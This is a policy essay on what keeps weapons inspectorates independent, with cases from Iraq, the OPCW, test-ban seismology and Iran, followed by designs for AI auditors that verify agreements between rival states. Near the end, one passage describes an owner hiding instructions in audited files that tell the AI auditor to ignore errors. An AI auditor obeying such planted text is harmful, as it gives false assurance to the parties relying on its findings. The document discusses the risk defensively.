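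*The Independence of International Organizations* (Haftel and Thompson, 2006) sets out criteria for scoring how independent an organization's design makes it. It applies them to regional economic groupings and uses regression analysis to explain why some are more independent than others. Nobody seems to have scored inspectorates in the same way, and a score based on written rules would miss some of the ways governments have gained control in practice.

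### The rules on paper

The test-ban organization's rules in this table will apply fully only when its treaty enters into force.

| Question | IAEA | Test-ban organization |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head? | The Board, with the General Conference's approval, for four years | The conference of all members, on the Executive Council's recommendation, for four years, renewable once |
| Who pays? | Members, on a scale modelled on the UN's | Members, on the UN scale adjusted for membership |
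| Who can refuse an inspector? | The inspected state, at any time | Any state, but not once it has notice of an inspection |
| Where does information come from? | Declarations, inspections, public sources and governments' intelligence | Its own network, plus governments' data in requests for inspections |
| Who can change a report? | The director general must pass inspectors' findings of non-compliance to the Board | Members can check any summary against the raw data |

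Article VII of the IAEA's Statute bars the director general and staff from taking instructions from anyone outside the Agency, and the director general swears an oath to that effect. But the same article puts the director general under the control of the Board, which consists of governments, so a majority of the Board may give orders that Washington or Moscow may not give alone. The Statute contains no procedure for removing a director general before the four-year term ends.

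Under the IAEA Statute, the General Conference must approve most of the Agency's reports to the United Nations and can send them back with recommendations. Reports of non-compliance are exempt, so an accused country cannot use a friendly majority in the Conference to delay or soften one.

The IAEA's budget needs two thirds of the votes cast, so no single country can vote it down. If all 35 Board members vote, at least 12 must vote against the budget to block it. A large contributor can do more damage by not paying. Members lose their vote only when their arrears reach two years' contributions. The United States pays roughly a quarter of the regular budget, so it could owe almost half of a year's budget and still vote. A country that pays 0.1% would lose its vote once it owed 0.2% of the budget, which is too little to have much effect on the Agency.

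The UN scale of assessments for 2025–2027, which guides what members pay to the IAEA and the test-ban organization, sets the American share at 22% and the Chinese share at about 20%. A body funded in these proportions would depend on the two countries for more than 40% of its income. Contributors can also choose which activities to fund. In 2001 the Bush administration stopped funding the test-ban organization's preparations for on-site inspections but kept paying for its sensor network.

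A country's power to refuse inspectors can be just as damaging. The Statute requires the IAEA only to consult a country about the inspectors it sends, but the standard safeguards agreement lets the country reject any of them, or withdraw its acceptance later. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors who, according to Director General Rafael Grossi, made up about a third of the Agency's most experienced group there. If refusals get in the way of inspections, the director general can complain to the Board, but the refused inspectors remain barred in the meantime.

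The test-ban treaty has a better rule. Countries can object in advance to inspectors on a standing list, but once notified of an inspection, they cannot remove anyone assigned to it. A delegation agreement would need such a rule even more, because few people can examine a military AI system competently, and a government might end the inspections by refusing three or four of them.

### How American intelligence used the inspectors in Iraq

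After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. According to the United Nations (2000), UNSCOM relied mainly on staff lent and paid by governments. It also needed intelligence from governments, because Iraq was hiding things and UNSCOM had no spies or satellites of its own.

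UNSCOM's leaders, at least, knew about some of the American help. At UNSCOM's request, the United States installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages from the security services that were concealing the weapons. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* recounts that Washington gave UNSCOM the parts about weapons and kept the rest. The same services guarded Saddam Hussein, so the rest was useful to anyone who wanted to attack him. In January 1999 two American newspapers reported that this withheld material had helped the United States choose targets for air strikes the month before. American officials replied that Iraq was to blame for using the same people to protect its weapons and its leader.

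The United States ran another operation without telling UNSCOM. In 1996 UNSCOM began transmitting pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to its office in Baghdad. The American technicians who installed the equipment hid antennas in it to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. These messages had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task. The Washington Post revealed the operation in March 1999, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The White House would not comment directly, and both men who had led UNSCOM said they had known nothing about it.

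Scott Ritter, a former inspector, went further and claimed that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during an attempted coup in June 1996 and might have organized the coup. CBS News noted that he did not offer proof of everything he alleged.

Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998, and the last inspectors had left before the December air strikes, but these disclosures made it very hard for UNSCOM to return. Russia called for its abolition, and the Security Council replaced it in December 1999. Iraq had been accusing the inspectors of spying for years, and a good part of the accusation was true. Iraq had also used it as an excuse to expel first the Americans and then everyone else, according to the verification specialist Trevor Findlay's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* in Arms Control Today.

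### What the United Nations changed

The new commission, UNMOVIC, hired its inspectors as UN employees, who could not take instructions from any government. It could use experts on a government's payroll only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval. Only the chairman and one office received intelligence from governments, and UNMOVIC was to give none back.

The rule against giving anything back had a gap, because the office could tell governments what information would be useful. If inspectors asked an intelligence agency about a particular warehouse, for example, the agency would learn that they suspected it.

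A small share of Iraq's oil exports funded UNMOVIC, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*. The UN controlled the proceeds, so Iraq in effect paid for its own inspections but could not cut them off. The United States could not stop them by withholding its UN dues either.

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites during 111 days in Iraq, starting in late 2002. Iraq did not deny the inspectors access to any of these sites, though it obstructed private interviews with scientists. The inspectors found no undeclared chemical or biological weapons and credibly refuted American claims about mobile biological laboratories. An American-led team later searched for more than six times as long and did not overturn their conclusions.

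The new staffing rules probably explain little of the access inspectors got, because American and British forces were gathering nearby. The rules mattered more for the findings. UNMOVIC disagreed with the government that had the most intelligence and the strongest views, which would have been harder for inspectors on that government's payroll. UNMOVIC's independence did not protect Iraq from invasion, and the inspectors had to leave in March 2003, before they had finished.

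UNMOVIC's rules covered inspectors more thoroughly than equipment, even though technicians had brought in the hidden antennas. An AI intermediary would also need people to install and maintain its hardware, and a rival would have good reason to ask who employed them.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) since it began work in 1997. In early 2002 the United States demanded that he resign. In a statement to the other members, published by the OPCW (2002), the United States accused him of an abdication of "transparency, of responsibility, and of judgement" and denied that it was bullying the organization.

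Bustani had a different explanation. He had been trying to get chemical weapons inspectors into Baghdad while the United States was making its case against Iraq, and said this had "caused an uproar" in Washington, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. John Bolton, the American under secretary of state who led the campaign to remove him, said he had tried to persuade Bustani to spare the organization a vote. But one of Bolton's former deputies agreed that the inspection plan was a particular reason for wanting Bustani out, according to the Sun Journal. That makes Bustani's account believable, though he could also have been a poor manager.

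The OPCW's executive council rejected the American motion against the director-general, José Bustani, on 22 March (Dawn 2002, *US fails to oust chief of C-arms agency*). The United States then took the matter to a special session of all the members, where some delegations booed when it failed to produce a promised document explaining its allegations (The Irish Times, *US succeeds in ousting head of chemical weapons body*). On 22 April the members voted 48 to 7 to remove him, with 43 abstentions (Brugger 2002, *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*).

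Removing the OPCW's head needed two thirds of the votes cast, and 48 of the 55 votes, or 87%, were in favor. But the OPCW had 145 members, so only a third of them had voted for removal. If the rule had required two thirds of all members, the United States would have needed 97 votes, about twice as many as it got. As in the IAEA's votes on Iran, abstentions did not count, which made removal easier.

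Bustani complained to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. According to a summary by the Brazilian legal site Migalhas, he argued that "lack of confidence" was too vague a reason for dismissing him and that the members had given in to political pressure. The tribunal ruled for him on 16 July 2003 (Stanič 2004), setting aside the dismissal and awarding him compensation. It reasoned that officials cannot be independent if governments can dismiss them at will. By then the OPCW had had a new head for about a year, and Bustani did not get his job back.

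The tribunal treated Bustani's dismissal as an employment dispute, but *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* points out that the head of an international organization is more than an employee. Members still need a way to remove someone who is dishonest or incompetent. They could list the permitted grounds in advance, require a majority of all members and let a tribunal hear the case before the dismissal takes effect. Under a delegation agreement with only two parties, removal would have to require the consent of both, or each could dismiss any head whose findings it disliked. Limiting the head to a single term would also help, because a head who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please anyone.

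### Intelligence from governments

Inspectors have good reason to accept intelligence from governments. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, explains that inspectorates and intelligence agencies have complementary strengths. Governments regard inspectors as legitimate and so let them in, but the agencies are better at finding the first signs of a hidden site. Without such tips, an inspectorate may spend years checking declared buildings, as the IAEA did in Iraq before 1991.

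Governments often keep such evidence to themselves. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but did not publish them. The superpowers had faced the same choice with their satellite photographs, which they could publish to expose a violation or withhold to protect the source. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* recounts that after the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, an internal CIA memo warned that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid".

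Their solution is an organization that can keep a secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 6 from exposing a violation and loses 10 if it loses its source. It will not publish the evidence, because that would reveal the source. If it can tell inspectors in confidence, and the chance of a leak is *q*, its expected loss is 10*q*, so it will share the evidence as long as *q* is below 60%. The inspectors then check the information and announce their conclusion without the sensitive details.

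In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) found that governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA after the Agency improved its protection of secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They compiled new data on these disclosures, using CIA and IAEA documents and other archives, and analysed every known case of nuclear proliferation.

The first finding is more convincing. Countries start and abandon nuclear programmes for many reasons, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in suspected facilities came from better secrecy. Archives are also an imperfect record of secret sharing, since governments decide which files to release.

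Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that a government can influence whom the inspectors investigate by giving or withholding intelligence. It can report its enemies and keep quiet about its friends. Even if every tip were true, the inspectorate would then look mostly at one side.

The accused country, for its part, complains that its enemies supplied the evidence and that it cannot examine it. Other governments gave the IAEA documents about Iran's past weapons work. For years Iran called them forgeries and protested that it could not have copies of many of them. In 2012 Russia objected to "intelligence-driven" safeguards. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, found that specialists had been changing the safeguards system for a decade without explaining the changes even to the Agency's own members.

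The complaint has some merit, because intelligence can be false. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents passed on by the United States about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. But in 2015 the Agency concluded that Iran had indeed run a coordinated effort related to nuclear weapons before the end of 2003. An accused state will call the evidence forged whether or not it is, so inspectors need to be able to test it themselves.

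The tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia had a partial answer, which Carnegie and Carson describe: it could use secret intelligence as a lead to other evidence. Arms inspectors can do the same. They can use a rival government's satellite photograph to decide where to go, then base their finding on samples they take there, which the accused country can analyse too. This fails when the accused country keeps inspectors out, as North Korea did in 1993, because the intelligence may then be all they have.

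Under a delegation agreement, one government might tell the AI intermediary that its rival was letting software at a certain base approve strikes. The intermediary could then ask for that base's logs and those of several others chosen at random, to avoid revealing the source. It could base its finding on the logs alone. It should also record how many of its investigations began with a tip from each side, since a lopsided count would be a warning to both governments that one of them was steering the intermediary.

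### No single party in control

These cases suggest that a technical body stays neutral only if no single party can cut off its money, supply its key staff or control what it learns. Formal promises of independence are not enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention barred Bustani from taking instructions from governments, but this did not protect him when one government organized a vote to remove him.

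The IAEA gets some protection from its size, because most of its members have no stake in any particular dispute. An agreement between two rivals would lack that protection. If each paid half the costs, either could halve the budget by stopping its payments. They could reduce this risk by paying in advance. A body that cost $100 million a year and held $100 million in reserve could keep working at full strength for two years after one side stopped paying. Its inspectors could come from countries outside the agreement, on the body's own payroll, though it may be hard to find enough experts who have never worked for an American or Chinese AI company.

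## How findings and standards of proof become political

Even well-funded, independent inspectors cannot stop governments from disputing their findings. A government can argue that the evidence leaves too much doubt, as American officials did in the 1980s about the size of Soviet nuclear tests. It can also attack the people who produced the evidence, as Iran and Syria have done.

### Three inspections or seven

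The 1963 talks on a complete test ban stalled partly over how many on-site inspections to allow. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year. Washington wanted seven, down from ten, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. American officials said they needed that many because the Soviet Union could hide underground explosions of less than five kilotons. Each number reflected a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, and, as Daley points out, no seismologist had derived either one. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording.

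Seismology could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 tremors a year look suspicious and five of them are secret tests. Inspectors who visit three at random have a 20% chance of reaching at least one test, and visiting seven raises the chance to 42%. Choosing the most suspicious tremors would raise it further, but someone would still have to decide what chance was high enough.

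Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* follows such disputes through the test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton. In Daley's summary, technical evidence limits the range of reasonable positions, and politicians choose within it. For example, opponents of a ban assumed ideal conditions for muffling a test in a cavity and treated any remaining chance of cheating as unacceptable, while supporters stressed how difficult the muffling would be.

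The Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin said that arguing about verification before there was a treaty was like arguing about how to store the skin of a bear still in the woods. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, considers this unfair to the Americans. A government can reasonably want to know how it will check a promise before accepting it.

### How Kazakhstan's rock made tests look bigger

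The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts how the negotiators arrived at that number. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defense secretary insisted. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits.

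Estimating an explosion's yield from its seismic signal was harder. The Americans had based their formula largely on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs more of the signal than the colder rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) puts the difference at about 0.3 to 0.4 units of body-wave magnitude.

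In the formula for Kazakhstan, magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield. An error of 0.35 in the magnitude therefore multiplies the estimated yield by

10^(0.35/0.75) ≈ 2.9

and a test of exactly 150 kilotons looks like one of about 440. (With 0.81, the figure for Nevada, it looks like about 405.) The Americans had already seen this happen with one of their own bombs. In 1965 they exploded 80 kilotons in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave 300.

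When the United States and the Soviet Union began observing the 150-kiloton limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives the correction as 0.2 magnitude units and says the evidence already supported at least 0.40 for Kazakhstan. Even if the correction should have been only 0.35, the remaining error of 0.15 would make a 150-kiloton test look like a 240-kiloton one.

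The panel made a policy decision when it deliberately estimated yields high. A government may well fear a missed violation more than a false accusation, but later officials treated the high estimates as evidence of cheating. The panel could have reported the most likely yield and let the people choosing a response decide how cautious to be. An AI intermediary trained to lean towards caution would create the same problem, because governments reading its estimates could not tell how much came from the evidence and how much from caution.

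During the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. Random error will produce some estimates over the limit for any country that tests right up to it. Evernden and Marsh applied a correction of 0.45 and still got an average of about 175 kilotons for five large Soviet tests. They thought small errors in the formula or differences in the rock could explain the excess. The seismic evidence was therefore consistent with Soviet compliance but did not prove it.

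### A standard that moved

American officials told Congress that seismic estimates were accurate only to within a factor of two, so a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment answered that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and that the chance of three such tests all measuring that low was about one in 64,000. This calculation covers only random error. It does not cover systematic error, such as too large a correction for Soviet rock, which would have made every Soviet test look smaller than it was.

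Ruling that out required measuring explosions of known size at the Soviet site. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification. Some senators refused to ratify it because the yields were too uncertain, which held up data that could have reduced the uncertainty. The two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988, and the treaty's original terms gave neither an independent way to check the other's figures.

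In 1974, US officials had considered it good enough to estimate yields to within a factor of two. In the 1980s President Reagan called for a different method, CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable at a speed that indicates the yield. Officials said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, which then became the new standard. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, many people believed that officials had chosen this figure because CORRTEX could meet it. The Office argued that seismology could do about as well once the Soviet site had been calibrated.

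CORRTEX works only if the host announces a test and lets foreigners drill beside the bomb, so it would be useless for catching secret tests under a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine argue that this limitation was part of its appeal to officials who wanted to keep testing. Neither was a neutral observer, since Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group involved in test-ban monitoring. But they cite Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan defence official who opposed a ban himself. Gaffney wrote that some people in the government saw the method's limitations as virtues because discussing it used up time.

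The treaty's critics also used the uncertainties in seismology. The Heritage Foundation paper *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* cited "path bias", the distortion of seismic waves as they travel through the ground, as a weakness of seismic monitoring. This was a fair objection to uncalibrated monitoring, but it was also a reason to calibrate.

### Measuring each other's explosions

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each country's test site. Researchers from three American universities set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The Soviets also set off chemical explosions of known size nearby. A station 255 km away clearly recorded one of just 10 tonnes.

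The project showed that the Soviet Union would accept American instruments on its territory, which negotiators had thought unlikely in the 1970s. Members of Congress then proposed 12 government stations. The White House rejected the plan but kept complaining that seismologists lacked data from Soviet territory.

At the Washington summit of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would measure an explosion at the other's test site. The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), and the second followed near Semipalatinsk in September. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the project as the first chance for scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories to work together. An American participant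 told the Los Angeles Times that the American side had never seen Soviet yields or geological data before.

The Nevada result was awkward for Washington. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX gave a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons. The State Department said the explosion had complied with the treaty, which was reasonable because the CORRTEX readings exceeded the limit by less than the method's margin of error. But Washington had not made the same allowance for Soviet tests.

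In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) and wrote only that past evidence had suggested some. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the joint experiments with making ratification possible. The end of the Cold War must have helped too, but the scientific cooperation had lasting results. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) reported that seismologists now knew yields at the major test sites.

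### Iran's charges against the IAEA

Joint measurements are less useful when a government objects to the inspectors themselves. Iran has accused the IAEA of bias, leaking information and giving its enemies a pretext for war.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Agency's Board passed a resolution finding Iran in non-compliance. A few days later Director General Rafael Grossi told CNN that the Agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, replied that this came too late. He said Grossi had obscured the truth in a biased report, that Western governments had used the report to draft the resolution, and that Israel had used the resolution as a pretext to attack. Grossi later said on CBS that nobody could believe the war had happened because of an Agency report, and that the report had contained nothing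 new.

The Agency stated openly in its report of 31 May that it had no credible indications of a continuing secret weapons programme, though most of the report was about what Iran had failed to explain. Israel had also been planning an attack for months. The report is therefore unlikely to have caused the war, but the resolution may have made the attack easier to justify.

In November 2026 Iran told IAEA members that information from inspections could reach the United States, a Board member, and help it plan attacks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the interruption of monitoring reversed cause and effect. The Agency says that its lack of information about Iran's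 nuclear material is a proliferation concern that needs urgent attention, and that inspectors can return at short notice.

That position comes from a confidential report that the Associated Press saw on the day the Agency sent it to members. This supports part of Iran's complaint, because member governments may leak what the Agency reports to them even if its staff leak nothing. The Agency could perhaps tell the Board how much uranium it had accounted for without disclosing the locations. But neither side has really answered the other, because the Agency's reply is about Iran's obligations and Iran's complaint is about its safety.

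### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in an apparent chlorine attack in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. A week later, before inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had reached the site, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government targets. The inspectors' findings could therefore embarrass either those three countries or Syria and its ally Russia.

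In March 2019 the OPCW reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Its fact-finding team had no mandate to say who had used it. In a paper leaked that May, Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, judged it more likely that the two gas cylinders had been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which suggested that rebels had staged the attack. Another inspector had complained that a draft report misrepresented the evidence. Russia and Syria took up both men's claims, and José Bustani, the OPCW's ousted former head, supported the dissenters.

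The OPCW replied that Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding team and that the other man had left before the team did most of its analysis. Its director-general, Fernando Arias, said the two men were not whistle-blowers and that they could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Their supporters wanted the OPCW to let all the inspectors involved discuss the evidence openly.

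In January 2023 the OPCW's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. They had considered the theory that rebels staged the attack and found no support for it. Syria and Russia rejected the report. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, medics who had treated victims told Agence France-Presse that his government had pressured them into denying the attack.

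The evidence now strongly favours the OPCW's conclusion. But because the objections came out through leaks, a disagreement among staff looked like a cover-up. The OPCW could have published the dissenting analysis along with its reasons for rejecting it. A body that monitors AI could also keep every draft of a finding, so the parties could see who had changed what.

### When secrecy and doubt feed each other

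Daley warns that disputes over proof could become a vicious circle in AI agreements. He imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare large AI training runs in advance. Each government fears spying, so it restricts the data it shares. This creates more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the deal use to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis may make this worse, since the software that finds violations can also find secrets in the same data.

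The Iranian case is similarly circular. Iran keeps inspectors out partly because it fears that the information they gather will help an attacker. The IAEA's Board has responded to the resulting uncertainty by demanding more information.

The dispute over Soviet tests fits less well. After 1986, Soviet secrecy was no longer the main obstacle, because Moscow was letting American scientists in while Washington was demanding more proof. The joint experiment reduced the doubt by revealing information both governments could safely share, such as the size of one explosion and the properties of the surrounding rock. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted arms control agreements, which helped. Daley too recommends joint tests, along with limits on what monitoring reveals, but expects them only to slow the circle.

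Joint tests of AI would also go out of date faster than the experiment in Kazakhstan, where the rock stayed the same. An AI system may behave differently after its next update, so engineers would have to repeat their tests throughout the life of an agreement.

### Agreeing in advance on what counts as proof

Shared data and honest error margins are more useful if the parties decide, before anyone makes an accusation, how far over the limit a measurement must be to count as a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this to enforcing a speed limit, where police do not ticket a driver whose radar reading is slightly over. It suggested that an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation of the 150-kiloton limit.

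Even a generous margin can produce false accusations. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, about 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test fall between 115 and 195 kilotons, and 2.5% are higher. If a country runs 20 such tests in a year, the chance that at least one estimate exceeds 195 is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the parties require two such results before making an accusation, the chance falls to about 9%. The threshold treaty came with a similar allowance, under which one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A delegation agreement could likewise allow for a few missing approvals, as long as the parties settled on the number before seeing each other's logs.

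Rules like these cannot make a government want an agreement. By 1990 the size of Soviet tests was no longer much of an issue in Washington, but the Bush administration still told the Senate it would need an undefined period of experience with the treaty before considering tighter limits. The United States stopped testing in 1992 because Congress imposed a moratorium.

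## Proposals for AI systems that monitor and arbitrate agreements

If an agreement allows a few missing approvals, someone has to count them. Researchers have published several designs in which an AI system would do this kind of checking for parties that do not trust each other. Most have other purposes, such as auditing a company's software or limiting the training of powerful AI models, but their methods could also work for a delegation agreement.

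Suppose two rival states agree that a named officer must decide whenever military software proposes to treat an aircraft, ship or vehicle as hostile. Each state's software makes a million such proposals a day (an invented figure) and logs the evidence, the officer's name, the decision and a digital signature for each. An AI intermediary checks a random sample of each log and reports whether an officer decided every sampled case. Neither state may read the other's log, because it would reveal what the other's sensors can detect.

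### A model with no memory and two possible answers

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes the simplest design. Two parties agree on an AI model, its instructions, the data it may receive and the answers it may give. They then enter their private data, and the model answers and retains none of the data.

In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords unencrypted. The two jointly approve the instructions for a model that reads the company's code but can output only "YES" or "NO". In the military example, the two states might instruct the model to answer "YES" if any case in the sample lacked an officer's decision.

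This is an information barrier, like the devices that measure a warhead and show only a coloured light. Shumailov and colleagues imagine building the model into a chip that the parties could X-ray and compare with its blueprints. Like the AVNG plutonium detector, the chip would have radio shielding and memory that loses its contents without power.

Cryptography can sometimes do the job of a neutral AI without a trusted third party, and with mathematical guarantees. But it works only for tasks that can be defined exactly, and it requires too much computation for large, messy ones. An AI model can handle less well-defined tasks, such as reading an officer's handwritten note, but nobody can prove that it will read the note correctly.

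Shumailov and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model of the time, on a puzzle with exact rules, and it was right only 35% of the time. Models have improved so much since then that the score no longer matters. But the model did better when it wrote a program to check the answer, and that finding is still useful. In the military example, an ordinary program should check the signatures, and the model should handle the free text.

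They acknowledge that their requirements are only partly achievable so far. They also note that no standard exists for who runs the model, and suggest a neutral host that all the parties trust. That again raises the problem of who would fund, staff and control the host.

### An auditor with a limited number of answers

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes an AI auditor that can search files. It runs in a secure enclave, a part of a processor designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read its contents. Before the audit, the owner of the files computes a digital fingerprint of each one, so that the auditor can detect whether the owner later swaps a file. The other party then asks the auditor questions, which it can answer only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

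A choice among four answers carries two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, too few to reveal a whole 256-bit secret key. If the military auditor gave a separate answer for each of 300 sampled cases, it could reveal up to 600 bits a day. It would be safer to check all 300 inside the enclave and release one answer for the whole sample.

Rowstron tested the auditor on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. When the questioner had the wrong paper, the auditor correctly concluded every time that the code did not match it. The auditor was less consistent on questions of judgement, such as whether the code seemed complete or was of professional quality. Three of these questions concerned only the code, so switching papers should not have changed the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron puts the change at less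 than 20%, which is true only as a share of all 105 answers. The two states should therefore ask the auditor whether an officer signed before the order went out, not whether the officer considered the evidence properly.

The experiment simulated the enclave and sent the files to a commercial AI model outside it. No general staff would send its targeting log to such a model. The alternative is a smaller model that fits inside the enclave, but it may perform worse.

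The owner can also try to mislead the auditor by hiding instructions in the files, such as a line telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron does not expect to prevent this, because the auditor has to read the files. Instead, both the owner and the auditor sign a running record of everything the auditor read, so an attempt leaves evidence. This could deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but there may be no court to hear a case between two great powers. The detailed record is also encrypted so that only the owner can open it, which means a state accused of tricking the auditor would decide whether anyone else could see the evidence.

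### Appeals and return visits

*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* presents a working prototype of a similar auditor. The prototype runs a publicly available model in a real enclave, following a plan that both parties have signed. The plan can limit the output to a single bit.

If the model reports a problem, the prototype's procedures also give the accused party a fixed time to appeal by supplying more evidence or suggesting a further question. The model considers either one inside the enclave. This resembles the IAEA's practice of asking a government to explain a discrepancy before the Board votes. A public ledger would list failed appeals to expose any party that keeps rewording its evidence until the model accepts it.

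The argument for appeals is too optimistic for arms control. It assumes that evidence to refute a false accusation must exist somewhere, and that the accused has every reason to produce it. But South Africa cooperated fully with the IAEA and still could not document everything its enrichment plant had done. Evidence can also be destroyed, for example if an officer approves a strike by radio during an attack that destroys the recording.

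The enclave can show that a check ran on certain data, but not that the same activity is absent elsewhere. This is the old problem of completeness, and the proposed solution is again human inspection. Auditors would have to return periodically, with wide access, to confirm that the checks were still connected to the systems in use and to look for new questions.

### Each side brings its own computer

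Enclaves require trust in the companies that make the chips and certify that they are genuine. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects that rival states would not accept this. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would let each state rely on its own computers and compare the results. National technical means worked on the same principle, since neither superpower had to trust the other's satellites. The rest of the design looks more like an IAEA inspection, with continuous records and random checks:

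1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and compute digital fingerprints of it. Only the fingerprints leave the building.
2. An optical splitter sends the same fingerprints to both states. In its simplest form it is two glass fibres fused together, with no electronics to tamper with. The owner of the servers recomputes the fingerprints to make sure that the taps have not sent anything else.
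3. The owner keeps the original traffic and lists what each stretch of it contains.
4. The rival state chooses some of the fingerprints at random. It sends its choice into a sealed room at the data centre, over a link that works in only one direction.
5. The owner supplies the matching records. At least three computers examine them, one trusted by the owner, one by the rival and one by a third party. They check the records against the fingerprints, repeat the AI computation and look for forbidden uses.
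6. If all the computers agree, both states receive the result. The signal first passes through equipment that removes any message hidden in the light or its timing.

In the military example, the taps would record an officer's approval coming in and the order going out, if both crossed the monitored link. The computers in the sealed room could check that the approval came first. But a program that automatically approved every case could produce the same traffic as an officer pressing a button.

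If the owner cannot produce a record that matches its fingerprint, the owner fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the owner may have lied about what it ran, or there may have been a technical fault. If the computers disagree, the only information that leaves the room is that they disagreed. A rigged computer could still leak one bit by disagreeing on purpose, so the parties would have to limit the number of disagreements.

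Each of these problems leads to an investigation, but Cankaya leaves open what that would involve and calls the question partly political. The parties would have to agree on a procedure that can tell an error from cheating. Otherwise a cheating party could blame every discrepancy on a malfunction, or ordinary malfunctions could destroy the agreement. If one check in a thousand gave a false alarm, 300 checks a day would produce about 110 false alarms a year.

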